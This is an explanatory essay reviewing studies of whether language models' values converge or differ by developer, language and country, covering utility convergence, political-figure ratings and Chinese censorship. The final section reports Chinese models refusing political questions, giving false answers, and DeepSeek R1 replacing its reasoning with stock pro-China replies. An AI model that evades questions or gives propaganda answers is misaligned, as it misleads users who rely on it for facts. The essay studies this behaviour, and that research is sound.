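# Evidence that language models' values differ by developer, language and country of origin

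## The evidence that models' values converge

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek build these models, and people use them for advice as well as facts. Some questions people ask, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants or what to do about a former partner who ignores an agreement, have no purely factual answer. A model's answers to such questions tend to favor some views over others, and a very large number of people now get answers from a few models. Researchers have therefore tried to find out whether different models favor the same views.

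Studies have reached conflicting findings on whether models' values converge. Some find that models come to favour the same things as they grow more capable, whoever built them. Others find that models judge political figures and events differently depending on the developer, its country and the language of the question. Convergence is the broader claim, and if it holds, it matters less who builds the strongest systems, because American and Chinese models would end up with much the same preferences.

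### Training a model and measuring its values

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage in almost any voice. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions, followed by preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Values can enter at either stage, through the opinions expressed in the web text or in the example answers, which people or models may have written.

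In this literature, a model's values are the stable pattern in what it prefers, praises or condemns. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the model feels anything. Researchers measure the pattern by giving a model a questionnaire designed for people, describing a dilemma and recording the advice it picks, or repeatedly making it choose between two outcomes.

### Utility convergence

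The best-known case for convergence rests on models' choices between outcomes. For *Utility Engineering*, a February 2025 paper from the Center for AI Safety, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 per cent, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the model two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and had it name the one it would prefer, without explanation. They generally put each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes, because a model with no preference often picks "A" whichever outcome has that label. Averaging over both orders turns that habit into an even split, as indifference should produce.

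Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about, so an algorithm chose the pairs likely to be most informative. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. It treats the utility of an outcome (how much the model favours it) as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and gives the probability of each choice as

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

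where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose x has a mean one unit above y and both variances are 1. The formula then predicts that the model picks x about 76 per cent of the time. Raise both variances to 4 and the figure drops to about 64 per cent, although the means have not moved. Fitting the formula to thousands of answers yields a list of 500 means for each language model, its utility vector.

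Mazeika and colleagues compared models by the cosine similarity of their utility vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They ordered the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which they used as a proxy for scale. Similarity was higher among the higher-scoring models. When they compared each model with its four nearest neighbours in MMLU score, they also found that the spread between their utilities narrowed as scores rose. They named this pattern "utility convergence". They saw something similar in a separate test with 150 American policy proposals, where most models clustered together on the left of a map that also included simulated American politicians.

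The paper speculates that values converge because large models pretrain on overlapping data, which shapes their evaluations as well as their descriptions of the world. It includes no experiment to test this explanation.

The models tested come from both American and Chinese developers, which partly answers the objection that the result shows only what Silicon Valley companies have in common. The main text counts 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, while the appendix lists 28 and 5. Of the 33 models in the appendix, 14 are Qwen models from Alibaba, the only Chinese developer included, and the other 19 come from six American organisations. The 33 models form 528 pairs, of which 266 join an American model to a Chinese one. Similarity across those 266 pairs would test the objection directly, but the paper does not report it separately. Another 134 pairs,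 about a quarter of the total, join two models from the same developer, where similarity is unsurprising.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests whether the measured preferences hold across deployment contexts, the settings in which a model is used, by repeating the procedure with 50 of the outcomes. An earlier part of the same study found that changing the context reorders a model's preferences between countries. Two models that agree when asked a question without context may therefore agree less when deployed.

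### How much of the trend is noise

Weak models answer erratically, and erratic answers lower measured similarity even when the underlying preferences are the same. Charles Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

observed r = true r × √(reliability A × reliability B)

Here r is the correlation between two sets of scores, and reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that is real rather than random error. (Cosine similarity equals correlation when the utilities average zero.) If two weak models' preferences truly correlate at 0.9 and each is measured with a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. For two strong models with the same true correlation but reliabilities of 0.95, it is about 0.86. On a chart this would look like dramatic convergence, even though the strong models' preferences are no more alike than the weak models'.

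Mazeika and colleagues give good reason to think the effect is large in their own data. They found that weaker models more often prefer x to y, y to z and then z to x, and that a utility function fits their choices less well. But they checked the stability of the fitted utilities only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A fairly simple remedy would be to fit each model's utilities twice, on separate halves of its answers, estimate reliability from the match between the halves, and correct the similarities accordingly. Until someone does this, the upward slope is weak evidence that values converge. The high similarity among the strongest models needs an explanation even if the slope disappears, because random noise cannot produce it.

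If noise were the only difference between weak and strong models, the numbers above imply that weak models should agree more with strong models (a correlation of about 0.62) than with each other (0.45). Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models, five of them Chinese-built, a choice between two tasks and then made each model start on the one it chose. When the tasks came from real occupations, weaker models tended to agree more with other weaker models, and stronger with stronger, so something besides noise separates the two groups in that setting. They suggest that the cause could be different training processes, or preferences that appear only in more capable models.

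In the same study, models agreed less when the choices were about work. The median correlation between two models was 0.79 for broad types of question, such as explaining a concept or giving relationship advice, and 0.63 for individual questions. For occupational tasks, it was 0.53 by industry and 0.46 by individual task. Averaging over a category removes noise, which probably explains some of the difference between the broad and narrow figures. Wang and colleagues also confirmed that more capable models had more coherent preferences on the question set. On the occupational tasks, that trend weakened and was no longer statistically significant once they excluded models with a strong tendency to pick the option in one position. The study measured preferences between tasks, which are quite different from moral or political judgements, and used only English prompts.

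### American and Chinese models on broad values

Besides trends across scale, there is evidence from comparing capable models built in rival countries to see whether they agree now. Three studies from late 2025 and early 2026 make this comparison, and all find less difference than one might expect.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared five American models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) with five Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed-1.6 and GLM-4.5). The models answered 15,000 questions built from 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about careers, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. Each question offered four possible actions, and each action expressed one of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include benevolence, security, tradition and power. The researchers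 recorded how often each model picked each of the ten values. These frequencies correlated at between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models.

That is nearly perfect agreement, but some of it comes from the test itself. The average model also correlated at 0.99 with the average human participant. A measure that cannot distinguish pooled Americans from pooled models is poor at telling respondents apart, and two models could give the same ten totals while disagreeing on many individual dilemmas. The contrast with human disagreement is also not quite fair. Correlations between individual participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, but each of the 47 people whose answers counted saw only about 107 usable scenarios, while most of the models answered 15,000 questions in five wordings. By the paper's own calculation, a person's rate of choosing a given value could be off by as much as 15 percentage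 points. Some of the variation between people is therefore the same kind of noise that lowers the correlations between weak models.

The study also compared the models' choices in the dilemmas with the values they reported on a standard 40-item questionnaire. Most pairs of models correlated above 0.85 on the questionnaire, but Gemini averaged only 0.70. Questionnaire scores and dilemma choices correlated at only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. The two methods therefore don't measure the same thing, and models that converge on one may not converge on the other. The dilemmas were in English, GPT-4o and Qwen wrote the actions, and Reddit posts may well have been in the models' pretraining data. Huang and colleagues attribute the uniformity to post-training, but the study did not vary post-training.

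In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, published in December 2025, Haslett, Huang and colleagues compared language models' answers to two surveys with those of people in China and the United States. They gave both surveys to ten American and ten Chinese models, 20 times in each condition. One was a 36-item moral questionnaire on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The other consisted of 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia or corporal punishment can be justified. The human answers came from about a thousand people for the moral questionnaire and more than five thousand for the World Values Survey.

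All 20 models answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey items, the models' cosine similarity to the Americans was about 0.30 higher than to the Chinese, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference to the gap. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap a little. Much of the skew came from a few topics. The models and the Americans both rated care highly, and both found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did.

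The study provides only limited evidence about convergence. It measured the distance between models and people, not between models, and two models can be equally close to Americans while differing from each other. It also left out most political subjects. The World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to some questions about security and political regimes, and the study used only the section on ethical norms. The omission matters because Buyl and colleagues found that models differ by origin on political subjects, and Chinese models often refuse to answer questions about them.

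*Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, November 2025) compares Chinese and Western models. It adds more breadth than new data, since most of its evidence comes from earlier studies of models such as Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and Llama 3. In dilemmas between two defensible values, models from both regions ranked the values in the same order. Taken together, they favoured truth over loyalty in 93 per cent of cases, the long term over the short term in 84 per cent and the community over the individual in 72 per cent. The stability of these priorities did not depend on region either. Claude and the Chinese GLM-4-Air kept stable priorities as dilemmas grew harder, while Llama's and DeepSeek's shifted. The paper reports no correlation between models, so its finding of similarity is less precise than the 0.99 correlation above. Liu, Gu and colleagues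 also concede that their moral frameworks are Western in origin and may miss Confucian or other collectivist ideas.

The three studies make it hard to argue that Chinese and American models have opposed general moralities. They provide less evidence about scale, since only Liu and colleagues report that models converge more as they get larger. In their study, larger models from both regions tend to keep to a choice even after the researchers attach bad consequences to it. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a shared move towards deontological ethics, the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever their results, and attribute it to scale rather than region. However, the trend is in how firmly models keep to their choices, and equally firm models can still make different choices.

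### Rival explanations

Capable models could agree for several reasons, and the reasons can operate together.

If scale itself makes models' values converge, large models should agree even when their developers use different text and post-training methods, and a small model should differ from a large one of the same family and year. The existing data cannot isolate the effect of scale, because larger models also tend to be newer. *Utility Engineering* lists models ranging from Llama 2, released in 2023, to models from late 2024. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, found that date mattered more than size in a different task, picking out the sentences in a document worth highlighting. On their agreement scale, two models from 2024 scored 0.056 and two from 2026 scored 0.178. Highlighting is not a value judgement, but the result is a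 reason not to attribute every trend in capability to size. Alibaba's seven Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters within one generation, would allow a cleaner test.

If models' values converge because the models are trained on shared text, base models should already agree before any post-training, and a model pretrained mostly on Chinese should differ from one pretrained mostly on English. Haslett and colleagues note that about half the text on the web is in English, which could push every developer's models towards the same values. There is little direct evidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to base models. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3 8B leaned less towards American values than the post-trained version did, which suggests that pretraining is not the only cause.

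If similar post-training explains the convergence, base models should instead differ or have no settled stance, and agreement should appear when developers train them to be helpful and harmless assistants. In an experiment, Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned base models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families on each of two sets of example answers and tracked the stance of their replies to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. WildChat contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, the small Llama model's share of neutral replies rose by 38 percentage points with WildChat but by only 1 point with Alpaca, which instead raised its share of supportive replies by 15 points. Most of the shift came within the first tenth of training. The Qwen model moved in the same directions, so the choice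 of examples had similar effects on the values of an American and a Chinese base model. Later preference optimisation with ordinary data changed little. The experiment used models with at most 8 billion parameters and did not alter pretraining, but it shows that post-training can create agreement between models from different countries.

WildChat also illustrates the last explanation, training on other models' outputs. The researchers think its neutral stance comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If this mechanism is common, a model should resemble the one whose outputs it was trained on more than it resembles other equally capable models, and a developer that excluded such outputs should produce a model that stands out from the rest. Haslett and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have trained on another model's outputs, citing OpenAI's allegation that the company used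 GPT outputs and anecdotes of a DeepSeek model identifying itself as GPT-4. They present this as speculation because developers keep their training data secret.

How strongly the agreement supports the models' moral judgements depends on which of these explanations is correct. If ten capable systems, built by competitors in two countries, reached the same judgements independently, those judgements would probably be right. For example, if a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and ten independent judges, each right 70 per cent of the time, all say yes, the odds that yes is correct rise to about 4,800 to 1. If nine of the judges copied the tenth, the odds are only 7 to 3, the same as with one judge.

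Models that share web text, post-training methods or each other's answers are much closer to the copying case. Scale alone doesn't fix this, since a larger model trained on the same text may only reproduce the opinions in it more faithfully. The calculation also assumes that each judge is better than chance at moral questions, which is part of the dispute. The shared values could still be right, but if ten models agree because they learned from the same sources, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than the sources themselves.

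## How 19 models describe political figures

Models built in different places differ more clearly on politicians, activists and soldiers than on the broad values and everyday dilemmas covered by most of the studies above. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 people and compared how favourable the descriptions were.

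The paper exists in three versions. Buyl and colleagues (2024) posted the first in October 2024, with 17 models, 4,339 people and two languages, English and Chinese. They posted a revision in January 2025 with 19 models and all six official languages of the United Nations. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in January 2026 with the same data and main results. The journal version describes the ratings as a measure of sentiment, while the preprints described them as moral assessments, and it lists more limitations. The first version is still useful because it includes a comparison that the later ones lack.

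### Turning descriptions into scores

The names come from Pantheon, a database of nearly 89,000 notable people drawn from Wikipedia. Buyl and colleagues kept people who were born after 1850, did not die before 1920, and had a Wikipedia summary in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They also set a popularity threshold, lower for occupations more likely to be divisive. Politicians and military personnel make up more than half of the list. It also includes some very famous people with no obvious politics, such as the footballer Romelu Lukaku. Westerners, especially Americans, are overrepresented.

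The researchers first gave each model a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", without hinting that they were interested in opinions. In a new conversation, they told the same model that "someone" had written the description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The model had to choose one of five labels from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers converted to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Claude, for example, summarised Snowden's leaks and their aftermath, then rated its own summary neutral.

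People ask chatbots who somebody is, so the first step is more realistic than a political questionnaire. In trials with 200 names, models often declined to give a moral evaluation, but they declined much less often when they gave the rating in a new conversation. The researchers ran the full study with the wording that produced the fewest unusable answers, and did not repeat the main comparisons with other wordings.

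The study treats each pairing of a model with a language as a separate respondent, and models answered only in languages they officially support. The paper reports 77 respondents and 307,307 responses, which is exactly 3,991 per respondent. However, its table of models lists only 68 pairings, so the table probably omits some.

Three filters then removed unusable responses:

- GPT-4o compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary. This removed 14.26 per cent of responses, in which the model had refused or had described somebody else.
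- Of the remainder, 0.36 per cent had no usable rating.
- The researchers dropped a person from a language if fewer than half of the models supporting that language still had a valid response. This affected 6.12 per cent of the combinations of person and language.

That left 257,417 responses about 3,978 people, or 84 per cent of the original total. Discarding refusals makes sense for comparing descriptions, but refusals can be political too. The Russian model GigaChat, for example, changed the subject when asked to rate its description of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Because refusals don't count towards a person's score, the study may understate the differences between models.

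To find patterns across thousands of people, the researchers used 61 tags adapted from the Manifesto Project, which classifies the positions in political parties' manifestos. Many tags come in pairs, such as support for the European Union and opposition to it. GPT-4 assigned tags to each person based on their English Wikipedia summary. A respondent's score for a tag is the average rating it gave people with that tag.

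### High agreement alongside systematic differences

Models tend to rate people with some tags higher than people with others, and some models give higher scores overall. To isolate the remaining differences, Buyl and colleagues zero-centred the scores by subtracting each tag's average across the groups being compared, then subtracting each group's average from what was left. An invented example with two models and four tags shows the effect.

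| | Tag 1 | Tag 2 | Tag 3 | Tag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model B, original score | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Model A, centred | +0.056 | −0.019 | −0.044 | +0.006 |
| Model B, centred | −0.056 | +0.019 | +0.044 | −0.006 |

The original scores correlate at about 0.97, so the models give high ratings to almost the same tags. After centring, A still rates the first tag relatively higher and the third relatively lower. Models can therefore agree closely overall and still differ systematically, so the near-perfect correlations that Huang and colleagues found do not contradict this study's results.

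Centring also means that the charts show the direction of the differences between models but not how much the models agree overall. With two models, the centred scores are always equal and opposite, however similar the models are. With four regions, the scores for each tag still add up to zero, so one region can fall below average on human rights even if models from every region rate human-rights campaigners highly. Correlations between the models' original scores would allow a direct comparison with the studies of convergence. The paper does not report them, but the data are public, so somebody could calculate them fairly easily.

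### Differences by language and region

Buyl and colleagues first used principal component analysis to find the main lines of disagreement. This method finds the direction in which respondents are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the next greatest spread. The first component explains 54.7 per cent of the variance and runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second explains 11.3 per cent and runs from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. These percentages are shares of the variation left after centring, so they describe the models' disagreement, not all their judgements.

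Models were generally on the progressive side when prompted in English, French or Spanish, and on the other side when prompted in Arabic, Chinese or Russian. Google's Gemini was strongly progressive. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was also strongly progressive in French and Spanish. Two Arabic-oriented models, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, were at the opposite extreme.

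The models' ratings varied with the language of the prompt, mostly as one would guess. In Chinese, they rated supporters of China relatively favourably and its critics unfavourably. In Russian, they gave higher ratings to supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union and to critics of the West. In the three western European languages, they favoured people associated with human rights, equality, minorities and the environment. The first version of the study, which used an older panel of models, found a similar effect. Switching from English to Chinese moved 14 of 15 models in the same direction. On average, the Hong Kong democracy activists Jimmy Lai and Nathan Law scored higher in English, and Deng Xiaoping scored higher in Chinese.

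The results were similar when the models were grouped by region. Western models were relatively favourable to people tagged for human rights, equality and multiculturalism, while Chinese models were particularly critical of China's opponents. Russian models tended to favour supporters of nationalisation and traditional morality. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and were relatively negative about people tagged for human rights, equality and minority groups.

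The starkest comparison is between Chinese models questioned in Chinese and American models questioned in English. The 20 people whom the American models rated higher by the widest margins are mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists. The 20 whom the Chinese models rated higher by the widest margins are mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. These are the extremes among nearly 4,000 people, so they are little guide to the typical gap. The two groups of models also differ in both country and language, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

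The regional averages have a milder form of the same problem, because the groups answered in different mixes of languages. According to the paper's table, about a third of the Chinese models' respondents answered in Chinese, compared with roughly an eighth of the Western ones. Some of the apparent regional effect must therefore come from language.

The first version compared Western and non-Western models in English only. The Western models still gave higher ratings to people tagged for human rights, equality and minorities, and to critics of China. The non-Western models rated supporters of nationalisation, centralisation and law and order more highly. Language therefore cannot explain the whole difference. But the non-Western group consisted only of two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's ERNIE-Bot, and Jais run twice, with and without its standing instructions.

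### Differences between developers in one country

Nationality does not explain all the differences between models. In the journal version, the six American models differed from one another even when they all answered in English. Compared with the other five, Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. The Anthropic and OpenAI models resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini.

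The four Chinese models, all answering in Chinese, also differed from one another. Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and leaned more towards the United States and Europe. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was relatively favourable to people associated with economic strategy and central planning, and leaned more towards China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market, while Alibaba wants to compete on international leaderboards. That is plausible, but the study has no evidence about either company's intentions.

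The researchers questioned these models in late 2024, and every developer has since replaced them. More recent comparisons use different methods but still find differences between American developers' models, with Grok the clearest outlier.

Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six models write essays, speeches and other texts in Swedish about 107 policy proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled how strongly each text supported or opposed the proposal, and the researchers averaged these labels on a scale from −2 to +2. When the request did not specify a side, Grok 4.3's positions correlated with those of the other models at 0.63 on average. The reported averages imply that the other five correlated with each other at about 0.85. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented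 migrants, Grok scored +1.22 and the others averaged −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83.

OpenAI's model also stood out, writing mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 9 for Grok. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, had a profile close to those of Claude, Gemini and the French model Mistral. So on Swedish domestic policy, the developer mattered more than the country of origin. Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking the automatic labels against human judgements, so small gaps deserve little weight. A gap of more than a point on a four-point scale is harder to dismiss.

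*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found a similar result using role-play. Eight models responded to 20 political scenarios, and three judge models scored the replies from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok averaged −8, and the other seven averaged between +25 and +39. Grok's average is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the gap between it and Claude, the closest model, is more than four times the standard error implied by the reported figures. The judges gave a deliberately balanced reply an average of +15.5, so zero is not a neutral point on this scale.

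The evidence on Grok is mixed. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations place Grok among the left-leaning majority of models. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) emphasises similarities among six leading models, which together produced 600 positive associations for the Democratic Party and 48 for the Republican Party. But these pooled counts could easily hide one model that differs from the rest.

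Later studies also found differences between models, but the groupings from 2024 have held up less well. In the Swedish study, Gemini had the highest average correlation with the other models, and in *PoliticsBench* it scored almost the same as OpenAI's model. Claude and OpenAI's model resembled Grok in 2024 but were far from Grok in the role-play. The models may have changed, or the tests may measure different things. Either way, a developer's position in one study does not reliably predict its position in another.

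### Do the models reflect their creators?

The study's title claims more than its results show. Buyl and colleagues did not survey employees or examine company policies to measure the creators' ideology, so the models can only be compared with what people commonly assume about each company or country. Some results fit those assumptions, including Teuken's position and the Chinese models' less favourable descriptions of dissidents. But few people would have predicted that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would resemble Grok, and in the study's first version, the French company Mistral's models were less favourable to supporters of the European Union than other Western models.

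The study also did not try to identify causes. Where a developer is based affects which texts it collects, which languages it supports and which laws it must obey. Any of these could alter a model's descriptions without anybody choosing an ideology. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) attributes geopolitical bias to post-training and says the language of the prompt amplifies it. If that is right, developers' decisions matter more than the available text. Even then, a decision made to satisfy a regulator or a customer need not reflect what the developer believes.

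Because each model rated its own text, a low score can mean an unfavourable description or a harsh reading of a fairly neutral one. Teuken, for example, often chose "very negative". Centring corrects for general harshness but not for harshness towards particular kinds of people. The researchers considered using one model to judge all the descriptions, but the scores would then have reflected that model's bias. Having every model rate every description would have cost too much. Having the models rate a few hundred of each other's descriptions would be affordable and would show how much of the difference comes from the descriptions themselves.

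Another weakness is that nobody systematically checked the tags GPT-4 chose. Snowden received eight, including support for human rights and support for Russia, presumably because Russia gave him asylum. A model that praises him for exposing surveillance therefore appears slightly more favourable to Russia's supporters. The January 2025 preprint says that tagging errors reduce statistical significance, but the journal version says that they do not. The preprint is probably right about random errors, which make people with and without a tag look more alike. Systematic errors are more worrying because they can cause a real difference between models to be mislabelled.

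The number of models also limits the conclusions. The tests for individual tags treat the thousands of people as the sample, so a significant result means that these models differ consistently across many people. It does not establish that Chinese models in general differ from American ones. The sample for that claim is four Chinese models and six American ones.

Origin is also correlated with size. Teuken has 7 billion parameters, Silma 9 billion and Jais 30 billion, while several of the American models probably have well over 100 billion. The Arab group, which differed most from the rest, consists of only Silma and Jais. If larger models have more similar values, as Mazeika and colleagues argue, small models should be outliers wherever they come from. But size explains the Chinese results poorly. DeepSeek's model has 238 billion parameters and Baidu's 260 billion, and being small would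 not make a model describe critics of the Chinese government in particular less positively.

The results support a narrower claim than the title's, that how favourably a model portrays political figures depends on who built it, where, and in which language it answers. Tijl De Bie, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026) that the differences may be relatively small in isolation but could matter a great deal because so many people use the models.

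### The case against neutrality as a goal

Buyl and colleagues describe the differences as ideological diversity and avoid the word "bias", which would imply a correct position to deviate from. Citing the philosophers Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, they argue that what counts as neutral depends on culture and ideology, and they do not conclude that developers should make their models neutral. In the interview, De Bie argues more practically that a model can present several viewpoints but still has to choose what to emphasise, and that people from different backgrounds will disagree about the right choice.

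The researchers conclude that a government that requires neutrality must define it, and can use the definition to suppress views it dislikes. They would prefer rules that make developers disclose the design choices likely to affect a model's ideology, and that prevent a few companies from dominating the market. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democracy needs open competition between opposing views. *Who decides what AI is allowed to say?* (De Bie, 2026) opens with John Milton's 1644 speech against the licensing of printing, and compares AI to the press, which liberal democracies keep free without expecting any newspaper to be neutral.

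Buyl and colleagues' warning about regulation is stronger than their philosophical argument. Disagreement between models cannot show that neutrality is culturally defined, as they suggest it does, because models could disagree even if a neutral position existed. And even if perfect neutrality is impossible, some descriptions are still worse than others, since a description of Jimmy Lai can be false or leave out his imprisonment. Letting a government define neutrality is dangerous whether or not a neutral position exists.

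The comparison with the press also may not hold, because newspaper readers can often tell a paper's political leaning and can buy another. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar politician sees one description, with no sign that a different model, or the same model in another language, would have given a more or less favorable one.

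## How Chinese models answer political questions

Buyl and colleagues discarded refusals before comparing models, but Chinese models differ most visibly from others in their refusals. Chinese law also restricts political content from developers, so researchers can ask how much of a model's political behaviour comes from the government.

### The legal requirement

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of principles, which includes patriotism and harmony. It also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, or that harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, before releasing a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithms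 with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to the regulator, 238 services completed these steps in 2024.

Enforcement continues after release. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had adopted strict standards for collecting web data, and that other companies had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content. So a company can comply by removing text before pretraining, training the model to avoid a subject, or putting a filter between the model and the user. Anyone who downloads the model gets the effects of the first two measures but not the filter.

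### Refusals and false answers

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) is the main comparison of Chinese models with models built elsewhere. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and the subjects of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek, from 2025. The other five were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Pan and Xu asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, but used fewer conversations for Ernie Bot.

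When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The non-Chinese models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to write less.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to identify her as a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek had the highest rate, about 22 per cent, while the GPT models ranged from 6 to 10 per cent. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at 8.3 per cent, within the GPT models' range. The researchers left out Llama because it sometimes answered in English.

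BaiChuan's rate of completely inaccurate responses, 8.3 per cent, evidently does not count refusals as inaccurate, or it would have been above 60 per cent. If the 8.3 per cent is a share of all responses, about 21 per cent of the answers BaiChuan actually gave were completely inaccurate. The automatic accuracy check agreed with human judgements only 83 per cent of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

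The false answers took several forms. One Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Another described China's management of the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third said that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. That may have been an ordinary error by a model with very little training data about him, although censorship could explain why there was so little.

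### Does the law cause the refusals?

Chinese models might refuse more often for reasons other than compliance. They may have been trained on text that was already censored, or their developers may have built them for different customers or had fewer resources. Pan and Xu made two comparisons to test these explanations.

Every model refused more often when asked the same questions in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if the training text mattered, but the language made much less difference than whether the model was Chinese. On 30 less sensitive questions among the 145, chosen to exclude dissidents and repressive events, Chinese models refused much less often and the gap with other models shrank. A model that was weak, or cautious about everything, should have refused these questions too.

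The second comparison is less decisive about the role of training text. Pan and Xu chose the 30 topics by judgement and checked that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information about them. Chinese text on these topics is available, so a model that had merely learned from censored text would also handle them better. Missing text alone still doesn't easily explain the high refusal rates, because models that lack information often make something up instead of refusing.

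The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Measures took effect and refused far less than the later Chinese models, which is some further evidence that regulation causes the refusals. But this is one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference. They caution that their study is observational and so does not establish that regulation is the cause. I still expect regulation is a large part of the explanation, since the law requires this behaviour and the regulator checks for it.

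### The same model on different services

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before it answers. Its weights are public, so researchers can run it outside China. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. About 90 per cent of the prompts came from Reddit and Twitter, and GPT-4o wrote the rest.

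R1 explicitly refused only 2.7 per cent of these prompts. For the other 97.3 per cent, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. When asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. A study that counted only explicit refusals would miss these stock answers.

The researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored, so the 10,030 prompts cannot show how often it censors. To measure this, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects, and two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, the subject it censored least.

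Other Chinese models behaved very differently from R1 on the 10,030 prompts. DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 censored about 13 per cent of them. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 prompts, mostly about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. The contrast with R1 is exaggerated because only prompts that R1 failed on were included, but 13 refusals is still very few for a model from a company under the same law. QwQ was much stricter on its official website, so Alibaba seems to have put most of the restriction in the service rather than the model.

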